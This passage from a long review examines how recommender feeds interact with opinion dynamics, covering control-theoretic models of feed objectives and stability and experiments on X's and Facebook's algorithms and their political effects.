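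In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, the predictive controller always did slightly better than the model-free one. In the sparsest networks, the feed shifted the average user's opinion by 0.5%, though the largest individual shift was 92.5% with the predictive controller and 91.6% with the model-free one. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would have had without the feed, so they exaggerate shifts for users whose opinion would have been near 0. In well-connected networks, the shifts were much smaller.

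One stubborn user can change the outcome. Sprenger and colleagues simulated six people, one of whom held a fixed opinion of 0. The other five started with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and did not listen to this person, but both feeds still moved their opinions toward 0. The predictive controller ended with 57% less mismatch between items and opinions than the model-free one, and shifted opinions 24.9% further on average.

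A simplified version shows why. Let all five moderates start at 0.7 and give a tenth of their weight to that initial view and the rest to the feed:

| Feed | Item shown in the end | Moderates' final opinion | Mismatch, Σ(xᵢ − u)² | Variance of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.70 | none | 0.068 |
| Model-free | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.011 |
| Predictive | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

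The stubborn user's opinion cannot change, so the easiest way to please all six users with one item is to shift the opinions of the other five. Nobody programmed either feed to favour the extreme view. The moderates here trust the feed far more than most people would, but the result is the reverse of the earlier example, where a feed that also sought engagement drove people apart. That feed could show each side something different, whereas this one must choose a single item for everyone.

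The same equations show how easily a network can be deliberately manipulated. A feed that showed only items at 0 would move these moderates to 0.07, and one that showed only items at 1 would move them to 0.97.

### Learning the network from clicks

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, drop the assumptions that the feed knows opinions and influences, and let it recommend something different to each user. Once it is running, the feed observes only clicks. It minimises

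−(expected number of clicks) + γ × (polarisation),

where γ sets how much polarisation matters. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and polarisation here is a penalty on extreme views. In the simulations it is zero for anyone between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows with the square of the distance beyond that. A population split evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 therefore scores as well as one where everyone is at 0. This controller has no reason to remove moderate disagreement, unlike those that minimise variance.

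*Online feedback optimisation* improves the recommendations in small steps while measuring the response. Each step requires knowing how a change in one person's recommendations will affect everyone's opinion. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, suppose 20% of each person's opinion comes from the feed, 20% from an initial view and 60% from listening to the group, with the same weights as before. Raising the stance of Ben's recommendations by 0.1 eventually raises his opinion by 0.035 and the other two by 0.015 each. The same change for Ana raises her own opinion by 0.032 but the other two by less than 0.011 combined. A feed designed to moderate the group should therefore start with Ben.

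The feed estimates these effects in a cycle:

1. It holds recommendations steady for 60 rounds and records how often each user clicks.
2. A neural network converts the click rates into estimates of opinions.
3. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy data, compares the change in opinions with the change in recommendations and revises its estimate of who affects whom.
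4. The feed moves each person's recommendations a little in the direction that should lower the total cost.

Early on, it also adds small random changes to the recommendations, because it can't learn their effects unless they vary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the process ends up near a local optimum, at a distance that depends on how good the estimates are.

They tested it on 15 simulated users, over 25,000 rounds and 50 repetitions. It achieved about 1.3% more engagement than a version that ignored the network, and its polarisation cost was about 9.3% lower. Raising γ reduced polarisation further with little loss of clicks, partly because of the assumptions about clicking. Seven of the users preferred posts close to their own opinion but still clicked on at least half of the others. The other eight preferred extreme posts on their own side, and they expect a larger loss of clicks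 if all users behave like these eight.

Although the feed is claimed to need only clicks, training its neural network also required users' opinions. The feed first showed users random recommendations in 500 separate trials of 100 rounds, and asked for their opinions at the end of each. Few platforms could ask that of their users. The table of influences between users would also grow from 225 entries for 15 people to a trillion for a million people, although most of those would be zero.

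Later work varies the design. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) cover several topics at once and find that rewarding engagement too heavily can destabilise the loop. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) keeps their model and contrasts it with a method that changes the social network's weights instead of the recommendations.

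### Recommending what the neighbourhood thinks

A simpler rule uses the network without estimating anyone's influence. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) have the feed average the opinions of the user and everyone whose influence can reach the user in at most d steps. The feed then offers the five creators closest to that average, and the user picks one. With d = 0, this is an ordinary personalised feed. With d = 1, the average covers the user and the people the user listens to directly.

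Creators also move toward the opinions of their audience. With d = 0, users gather around creators they already agree with, creators adjust to those users, and the groups become increasingly separate. Schüepp and colleagues prove a simple case of this, in which users do not influence each other and creators never change. A personalised feed then keeps each user with the same creator, and the user's opinion moves steadily toward that creator's.

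They simulated 600 users with opinions on two topics, 50 creators and an average of 11 connections per user. Clustering and satisfaction both fell as d rose. They measured satisfaction by how close the chosen content was to the user's opinion. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering had dropped sharply and satisfaction was still high. At d = 6, satisfaction was much lower. Giving users 21 connections instead of 11 reduced clustering even with d = 0. They also compared d = 0 and d = 3 in a simulation on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but with invented opinions and creators.

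It is less certain that this rule protects the range of opinion. In a network of 600 people, almost everyone is probably within six steps of any given person, so at d = 6 the feed aims nearly every recommendation at the average opinion of the whole population. This is similar to the model-free rule of Sprenger and colleagues, which pulls opinions together.

The measure of clustering cannot reveal this. It is the *silhouette coefficient*, which compares a, a user's average distance from others in the same cluster, with b, the average distance from the nearest other cluster:

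(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 the score is 0.89, which indicates a clear cluster, while a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 gives 0.2. If everyone moved halfway to the centre, a and b would both halve and the score would not change. A population can therefore have a low score whether it is spread across the whole scale or crowded around a single point.

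## When a feed's own objective destabilises or homogenises opinion

A platform can choose a bad objective for its feed even if it penalises the side effects of the engagement it rewards. If the reward is too large relative to the penalties, the feed that scores best on that objective may push opinions outward without limit, or there may be no best feed. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, work out when this can happen. A system designed only to predict what people think, with no reward for engagement, can instead draw opinions together.

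### The model and the platform's cost

In their model, person i's opinion on topic k changes at the rate

dxᵢₖ/dt = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(xⱼₖ − xᵢₖ) − aᵢ(xᵢₖ − bᵢₖ) + (Σₕ Cₖₕxᵢₕ − xᵢₖ) + (uᵢₖ − xᵢₖ).

The first term is the pull of neighbours, where gᵢⱼ is how much person i listens to person j. The second draws people back to an inner belief b, with strength a. The third links topics, so that someone who loses trust in a health agency may also change their mind about vaccines. The last term moves the opinion toward the stance u that the feed recommends, so a recommendation that matches the current opinion has no effect.

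If the recommendations stay fixed, opinions in this model always settle, however extreme the recommendations are. Instability can arise only because the feed keeps adjusting to the opinions it measures.

The platform minimises the sum of six terms, added up over all users, all topics and unlimited time:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −w_E x u | Rewards engagement, which is high when opinion and recommendation are strong and on the same side |
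| w_P x² | Penalises polarisation, measured as distance from neutral |
| w_D (x − x_eq)² | Penalises departure from x_eq, the opinion the person would reach with no feed |
| w_X u² | Penalises exposure effort, meaning strongly slanted recommendations |
| w_F (uᵢ − uⱼ)² | Penalises differences between the feeds of neighbours |
| w_C (u − x)² | Penalises mismatch between recommendation and current opinion |

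Despite its name, the effort term measures how slanted a recommendation is, not how hard it pushes someone's opinion. Showing neutral posts to someone whose opinion is at 0.9 therefore counts as no effort, even though it moves that person a long way. The neighbour term makes friends' feeds more alike.

### How much engagement is too much

For one person and one topic, the squared terms and products add up to

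(w_D + w_P + w_C)x² − (w_E + 2w_C)xu + (w_X + w_C)u².

With every penalty weight equal to 1, this is 3x² − (w_E + 2)xu + 2u². It is *positive definite*, meaning above zero unless x and u are both zero, if (w_E + 2)² is less than 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. This requires an engagement weight below 2(√6 − 1), or about 2.9. Above that limit, the engagement reward can exceed the penalties. At w_E = 4, for example, the best immediate response to someone at x = 1 is to recommend u = 1.5, which gives a cost of −1.5.

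For many people and topics, Mariano and Frasca require that

min w_D + min w_P + min w_C > (max w_E + 2 max w_C)² / (4(min w_X + min w_C)),

where the minimum and maximum run over all users and topics. When this holds, standard control theory guarantees a best feed that brings opinions to rest. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It combines the worst weights even if they belong to different people, and it ignores the neighbour term, which can only add to the cost. Mariano and Frasca also give an exact test of positive definiteness for some arrangements of weights, including any in which the neighbour term is absent.

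Even a cost that fails the exact test can produce a stable feed. For a person with no neighbours, an inner belief of 0 and an attachment of a = 1, the opinion x follows dx/dt = u − 2x. To hold the opinion at x, the feed must keep recommending 2x, which adds (7 − 2w_E)x² to its cost per unit of time. The feed therefore gains from holding an opinion away from neutral only when w_E is above 3.5. When w_E is between 2.9 and 3.5, the cost fails the test, but the best feed still lets the opinion return to 0, at a rate of √(3.5 − w_E).

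The condition does not depend on how attached people are to their inner beliefs. In this example, its limit of 2.9 is correct for anyone with an attachment of about 0.22 or less and too strict for everyone else. A heavy mismatch penalty widens the gap between the condition's limit and the true one. With a = 1, raising w_C from 1 to 10 moves the condition's limit only from 2.90 to 2.98, while the true limit rises from 3.5 to 8. Mariano and Frasca also find, in their earlier version without the mismatch term, that a cost exactly on the border is harmless if the engagement reward is mild, because opinions then settle by themselves.

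Stability says little about where opinions settle. If the same person has an inner belief of b, the best feed brings them to

x = b(8 − w_E) / (14 − 4w_E).

For many such people with no links between them, the results are:

| Engagement weight | Final opinion, relative to unaided | Variance, relative to unaided | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.33 | met |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | met |
| 2.8 | 1.86 | 3.4 | met |
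| 3.4 | 11.5 | 132 | not met, but stable |

A low engagement weight narrows the range of opinion, because the penalties on polarisation and effort both favour neutral content, while a high weight exaggerates whatever people already believed. At a weight of 2.8, the feed passes the test but still more than triples the variance.

### Three ways to fail

When the condition does not hold, the best feed may leave some direction of opinion unstable. In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, ten people all listen to each other and hold opinions on two topics. Their inner beliefs on the first topic average 0.63. The weights reduce the cost on that topic to (u − 2.5x)², where u is the recommended content and x is a person's current opinion. A feed that recommends content 2.5 times as strong as each person's opinion therefore has zero cost, and it is strong enough to overcome everything that holds opinions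 back. If the group's average starts at 0.63, it reaches about 3.9 after two units of time and keeps growing. The differences between people stay bounded because they listen to each other, so a platform that monitored only variance would miss the problem.

In a second example, the total cost has a lower limit that no feed reaches. Someone with an inner belief of 0 starts at x₀, and the feed recommends (3 − ε)x. The opinion then returns to 0 at rate ε, and the total cost is (−1 + ε/2)x₀². This is −0.95x₀² with ε = 0.1 and −0.995x₀² with ε = 0.01, so the platform always does better by keeping the person away from their inner belief for longer. But at ε = 0 the opinion never returns, and the total cost jumps to 0.

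The third failure can occur when inner beliefs are not 0. A feed normally handles such beliefs by adding a constant correction to its response to opinions, but sometimes no constant works. In Mariano and Frasca's example, suppose the inner belief is 0.5 and w_D is 1. The cost on the first topic is then (u − 2x)² − x plus a constant, and the equation for the correction p becomes 0 × p = 0.5, which has no solution. A feed that recommends 2x raises the opinion by 0.5 per unit of time indefinitely, and its cost keeps falling.

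The −x comes from the penalty on leaving the unaided opinion, since (x − 0.5)² = x² − x + 0.25. The engagement reward cancels the x² and leaves −x. Without the x², the penalty no longer keeps the person near 0.5, and the remaining −x rewards every further move in the same direction.

These equations put no limits on opinions or recommendations, but real opinions and posts can only be so extreme. A real platform's feed would probably keep recommending the most extreme content available, and the equations cannot describe what happens then because they leave out those limits.

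### Protecting the opinions people would reach unaided

Despite that failure, the w_D term is the closest thing in the cost function to a formal limit on steering. Most of the earlier controllers set one target for everybody, but this term gives each person a separate reference point, so it does not penalise disagreement that would have existed without the feed.

For the single person with a = 1, an engagement weight of 2.5 and the other penalties at 1, the feed exaggerates the opinion by 75% when w_D = 0, 38% when w_D = 1 and 7% when w_D = 10. The exaggeration never reaches zero, because the platform can always gain a little engagement by moving the opinion slightly away from x_eq. A cap on the distance from x_eq would be a stricter limit, but Mariano and Frasca's method does not handle hard limits.

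The term protects the opinions people would reach after influencing each other, which can differ from their inner beliefs. If friends would have talked someone out of a rare view, the term does not protect it.

The safeguard also relies on an estimate of where a person's opinion would have settled without the feed, which the platform cannot observe while the feed is running. Suppose a person would have settled at 0.4 but the platform estimates 0.6. With w_D = 10, the feed moves that person to 0.61, so a strong safeguard with a wrong baseline strongly steers opinion. The platform also sets the weights, which Mariano and Frasca describe as encoding its "normative choices", and the model does not require a high w_D.

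### Central and structured controllers

The feed that minimises this cost generally needs everyone's opinions to choose each person's recommendations. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, from September 2026, compares such a central controller with two structured ones that use less information. Finding the best controller for a restricted set of inputs is a non-convex problem, so the paper solves two easier problems. The first is to find a low upper bound on the cost that holds from any starting point. The second is to minimise a bound on the average cost over all directions in which opinions might initially be displaced.

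The test network has 20 people in four communities, with opinions on three topics. For the controllers, the communities form a chain of three blocks of 6, 6 and 8 people, with no links between the two end blocks. The structured controllers may not use opinions in one end block to choose recommendations in the other. This restriction is mild, since it still allows 304 of the 400 possible dependencies between one person's recommendations and another's opinions.

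All three controllers bring opinions to the same final values, because the designers calculate the best final state separately and give each controller the constant correction that leads there. Their performance differs only before opinions reach that state. The central controller has the lowest total cost by construction. The paper plots the extra cost of the other two over time but gives no figure for it.

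A smaller case suggests that the loss can be slight. It has two people, one topic, a link of strength 1, an attachment of 0.3 and the paper's weights, but leaves out the neighbour term. Averaged over random starting points, the objective to be minimised is about 1.3% higher when the feed responds only to each person's own opinion than when it uses both opinions.

Controllers that use less information while running still need a shared design. Although no link joins the two end blocks, they must coordinate to find the best final state because both influence the middle block. The designers must also know the network, the links between topics and everyone's inner beliefs.

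The chosen weights are well inside the stable region, with an engagement weight of 0.6 against a limit of about 2.9, but they would still narrow opinion considerably. An unlinked person with one topic and an attachment of 0.3 would settle at 49% of their unaided opinion, which leaves about a quarter of the variance.

### A system that only predicts

Engagement is not the only objective that can change the range of opinion. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, model a platform whose only goal is accuracy. Each round begins with people forming an opinion from two sources:

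starting opinion = (1 − β) × innate opinion + β × the platform's prediction.

β is a person's susceptibility to the platform. People then discuss the issue with their neighbours according to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with susceptibility α. The platform observes the resulting opinions, retrains, and uses its new predictions to choose what people see in the next round. In the basic version, it predicts perfectly, so each prediction equals the opinion the person expressed last time.

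Let Ana, Ben and Cleo have innate opinions of 0, 0.2 and 1, listen equally to each other, and have α = ½. If each discussion runs until opinions settle, the long-run results are:

| Susceptibility to the platform (β) | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.0007 |

The average opinion stays at 0.4 throughout. Opinions converge because the platform carries the compromise from one discussion into the next, where people start closer together and compromise again. If nobody listened to anyone else, perfect prediction would leave every opinion unchanged.

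Wu and colleagues present this as an equilibrium that differs in kind from those of standard network models. When discussions run to completion, however, it is the same as a Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium in which people are more open to their neighbours, with

α′ = α / (α + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

For α = ½ and β = 0.9, α′ is 0.91. Repeated prediction has the same long-run effect as weakening people's attachment to their own views.

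Their proof that variance falls as β rises requires everyone to have the same number of neighbours and the same susceptibilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof of full consensus covers any connected network in which every α lies strictly between 0 and 1, but only in the limit as β approaches 1, where innate opinions no longer have any direct weight.

Whether accurate prediction homogenises people depends on whether seeing familiar content displaces their own convictions or only repeats them. In Mariano and Frasca's equation, recommending people's current opinions changes nothing, because the pull of their inner beliefs keeps its full strength. In Wu and colleagues' equation, any weight given to the prediction is taken from the weight on the innate opinion. Wu and colleagues assume this displacement and do not estimate β from data.

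Less accurate prediction can homogenise people even without discussion. Wu and colleagues also consider a platform that observes only some users and predicts the observed average for everyone else. Suppose an unobserved user has an innate opinion of 0, ignores their neighbours and has β = ½. If the observed average is 0.6, this person ends at 0.3, influenced by people they may have no connection with.

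To test the idea beyond these simple cases, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,163 users of the social network Pokec. They used real links between users and took innate opinions from what users had written about smoking on their profiles, but simulated the users' responses to the platform. Over 30 rounds of retraining, the variance of opinions fell to nearly zero, whether the platform's predictions were perfect or came from the mean, linear regression or a neural network.

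The settings favoured this result, because β averaged about 0.9. They may also make the effect look more complete than it is. If everyone on a regular network has β = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and neighbours' innate opinions are unrelated, the formula leaves more than a fifth of the original variance.

The same loop amplifies deliberate steering. In one example, ten people all hear each other, with α = ½ and innate opinions of 0. The platform always predicts 1 for one of them, who accepts this completely, and predicts the others accurately. One of the others ignores the feed. This person ends at 0.05 if the remaining eight also ignore it, but at 0.16 if those eight have β = 0.9, because the accurate predictions keep feeding the false prediction's effect back to the group.

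Retraining also makes unaided opinions harder to protect, because a platform that estimates them from recent behaviour is measuring opinions that its own predictions have already shaped. With β = 0.9, it would observe Ana at 0.375 and Cleo at 0.44, whereas without the platform they would have settled at 0.24 and 0.64. If it took the observed values as their unaided opinions, the w_D term would measure no departure.

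## What X's feed did to its users' opinions

In 2023, the social network X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. "For you", the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Because anyone could switch, researchers could test the engagement-driven "For you" feed on real people without X's cooperation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved people's views on current political issues to the right. Switching people who already used the algorithmic feed to "Following" did not move their views back.

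### Switching the algorithm on and off

The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it until a second survey, about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

Dropout was almost the same for both feeds. The paper reports a rate of 21.8%, but its totals imply about 18%. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than others, but the main results held when the researchers accounted for selective dropout. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The figure was 89% in data from a browser extension that some participants installed.

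Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the design contained two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, random assignment switched the algorithm on for some and left it off for the rest. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, it switched the algorithm off for some. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive political effects are shifts to the right:

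| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All these political attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

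The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th. In raw terms, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. In the same two groups, 41% and 33% respectively did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

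The estimate for switching on is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The estimate for switching off comes from three times as many people and has an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had reversed the whole 0.12, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

### Why switching off did not undo the shift

Gauthier and colleagues looked for the reason in the accounts people followed, which they could check for 2,387 participants. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological "Following" feed too. After seven weeks of the algorithm, that feed contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched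 the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

The system has memory because its state includes the accounts people follow as well as their opinions. Engineers call this dependence on past inputs *hysteresis*. Suppose a person's opinion settles halfway between an inner view of 0 and the average slant of their feed, and the accounts they follow initially average 0. An algorithm that raises the feed's average to 0.4 moves the opinion to 0.2. If the person meanwhile follows enough recommended accounts to raise the average of those they follow to 0.3, switching the algorithm off lowers the opinion only to 0.15. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where links stay fixed, it would return to 0.

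That drop is a quarter of the original shift, about the largest drop the experiment's margin of error allows. If the memory is entirely in the followed accounts, their slant had nearly matched the algorithm's.

The experiment does not prove this explanation. Nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it compares people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who mostly had the default. The two groups differed in age, education and use of X. The asymmetry remained after reweighting the data to remove those differences, but people who reject a default may also differ in ways the survey did not measure. Opinions could also persist once formed, whatever the person follows afterwards. By the end, only 12% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed any conservative account, compared with 8% of those who had not. With so few new followers, much of the initial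 shift probably came from the recommended posts.

The algorithm's effect on opinions persists after it is turned off, which also makes it harder to apply Mariano and Frasca's penalty for moving people away from their unaided opinions. If X had turned the algorithm off for a sample of users, it would still have measured opinions the algorithm had helped to form.

### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

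An earlier, larger experiment found no political effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account by the lead author's university.

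On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half and increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made up the difference. People also spent much less time on both platforms. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

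The two experiments are compatible, because their results match where they tested the same thing. Participants in the 2020 experiment moved away from an algorithm they were already using, which corresponds to switching it off on X, and neither change had a political effect. Neither experiment changed affective polarisation. The effect on X appeared when people switched the algorithm on, which Guess and colleagues did not test. Facebook's algorithm may therefore have affected its users earlier, but these results are not evidence that it did. X is also a more political platform, and views on a current war or investigation may change more easily than the attitudes measured in 2020.

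If followed accounts preserve the effect, leaving the platform should have a larger effect than changing the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments that paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram. In 2018, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In 2020, deactivation lowered reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. These results fit the explanation loosely, since people who deactivate an account lose everything else on the platform as well as the accounts they follow.

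AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press report, describes a newer experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. It found no measurable effect on beliefs, trust in the media or polarisation. The accounts users followed cannot easily explain this null result, because the intervention cut exposure to the content itself. Either the beliefs outlast the exposure or this kind of exposure has little effect on them.

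Facebook's algorithm also changed during the 2020 experiment. Its owner, Meta, made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. Guess and colleagues had reported 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the emergency period covered only part of the experiment.

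A precise null result over a few weeks is weak evidence about effects over a decade. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of six weeks of altered ranking on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. But if an effect of 0.03 accumulated every six weeks, it would reach 1.1 in under five years. The Institute concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to polarisation, though it sees other reasons to doubt that social media did.

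### A shift without a known target

The X experiment measured how users' opinions shifted, but it does not show whether the feed was designed to shift them. A feed designed to make users more conservative could produce this result, but so could one that maximised engagement at a time when conservative posts attracted more of it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), considers the shift a plausible by-product of competition for attention. Comparing how the algorithm ranks conservative and liberal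 posts with equal predicted engagement could help distinguish the two explanations, because a feed with a political target would still favour one side.

The experiment estimated changes in average opinion, so it does not show that the range of opinion narrowed. The limited evidence on subgroups suggests that the range, if anything, widened. Democrats' views hardly moved, while Republicans and independents, who made up 54% of the sample, moved to the right. If Republicans and independents accounted for the whole shift, they moved by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the gap between them and Democrats grew by the same amount. The sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

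The extension also recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds, so exposure diversity can be measured directly. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, whose mixture stayed close to even. Measured by political leaning, Democrats therefore saw slightly more diverse posts, and diversity barely changed for the others.

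The types of source became less varied:

| Type of account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42% | 52% |
| Political activists | 22% | 27% |
| News outlets | 27% | 11% |
| Official accounts | 5% | 5% |
| Other | 5% | 5% |

The effective number of source types, calculated like the effective number of opinions, fell from 3.3 to 2.8. News outlets on both sides lost more than half their share of the feed, while activists on both sides gained. A platform could therefore truthfully report that its algorithm exposes people to more of the other party's views, even though activists had largely replaced journalists as the source of those views.

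### Replies to posts people dislike

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why an engagement-driven feed might promote content that its users reject. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked the users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with the values expressed in posts from accounts the user followed, and with those expressed in the subset of these posts that the algorithm promoted.

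Posts from followed accounts broadly matched people's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's promotions correlated slightly negatively with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication also found a mismatch for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted with theirs. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. When a user replies to object to a post, the feed treats the objection as interest and shows more posts of the same kind, which draw more objections. This loop would increase the mismatch between the feed and the user's values instead of correcting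 it.

The loop remains a hypothesis. The study was observational, and its record of personal engagement contains 961 actions by 149 people. Only 6.8% of those actions, about 65, were replies. Stanford University's (2026) summary of the study describes a feed that drifts further from people's values as it gets better at predicting their behaviour, but the study's data come from a single period and cannot show such a drift.

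The study also measured conflict with people's values, which is not the same as anger. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 study of Twitter, gives more direct evidence on anger. The political tweets that the engagement algorithm selected tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side than those in a chronological feed, and users were less likely to say they wanted them.

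X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has confirmed part of the mechanism. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that predicting replies was the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. According to Bier, X changed the formula in July 2026 to favour replies to friends' posts, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. If he is right, both X studies describe a feed that has since changed substantially, and one weight in a formula had a large effect on what people saw.

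Removing all posts that offend a user's values would not necessarily protect diversity, because those posts also come from outside the user's usual range. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could also create echo chambers.

### Ranking changes what people post

All these experiments take the supply of posts as given. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes the supply, because people who post learn which messages spread and write more of them. This adds a second feedback loop, from the feed to the people who write the posts, to the one from users' reactions to their feeds. The second loop affects every reader, including those who use a chronological feed.

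An experiment that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one could miss most of ranking's effect, because ranking can also change what people write. Suppose 10% of posts are angry, and ranking gives an angry post 1.2 times the reach of a calm one. Each month, people adjust what they write to match what reached readers the month before. After ten months, 41% of posts are angry. Researchers who then compared the feeds would find 45% angry posts in the ranked feed and 41% in the chronological one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Without ranking, the share would have stayed at 10%, so the full effect is 35 points.

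Randomly assigning individual users to different rankings cannot detect this change in what people post, however large the sample. The X experiment involved fewer than one in 10,000 of the platform's American users, so it gave nobody a reason to write differently. To detect the change, researchers would have to alter the ranking for a whole community or country, or track posts as a platform's formula changes.

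Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure the effect's size. But the figures from X show how strong the incentives were. News outlets' share of posts in the algorithmic feed was less than half their share in the chronological feed, while activists' share was about a quarter larger. If outlets respond by posting less, as creators do in De Pasquale and colleagues' model when their audience shrinks, switching to the chronological feed will not restore the lost posts.

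## A six-month test of feeds designed to reduce hostility

Moving people to a chronological feed did not change affective polarisation on X or Facebook, but chronological feeds aren't designed to reduce it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five feeds with social aims, four of them meant to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Taken together, the feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees, compared with an average gap of 40. The trial did not measure whether anyone's political opinions changed.

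Jonathan Stray, of the University of California, Berkeley, led the trial. Academic judges chose three of the ranking rules through a competition, and Stray's team chose the other two. Those two use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped pay for testing them.

### How each rule chose posts

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension fetched about the first 50 posts, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed the list that came back. The server could reorder, delete or add posts. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged. Every list had the same half-second delay, so a slower feed cannot explain the results.

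Two of the rules only reordered posts and comments. *Uprank Bridging* averaged six scores from a language-model classifier, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and put the highest averages first. (The researchers dropped a seventh score, for nuance, because it mostly measured how long a comment was.) *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted penalties:

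score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity.

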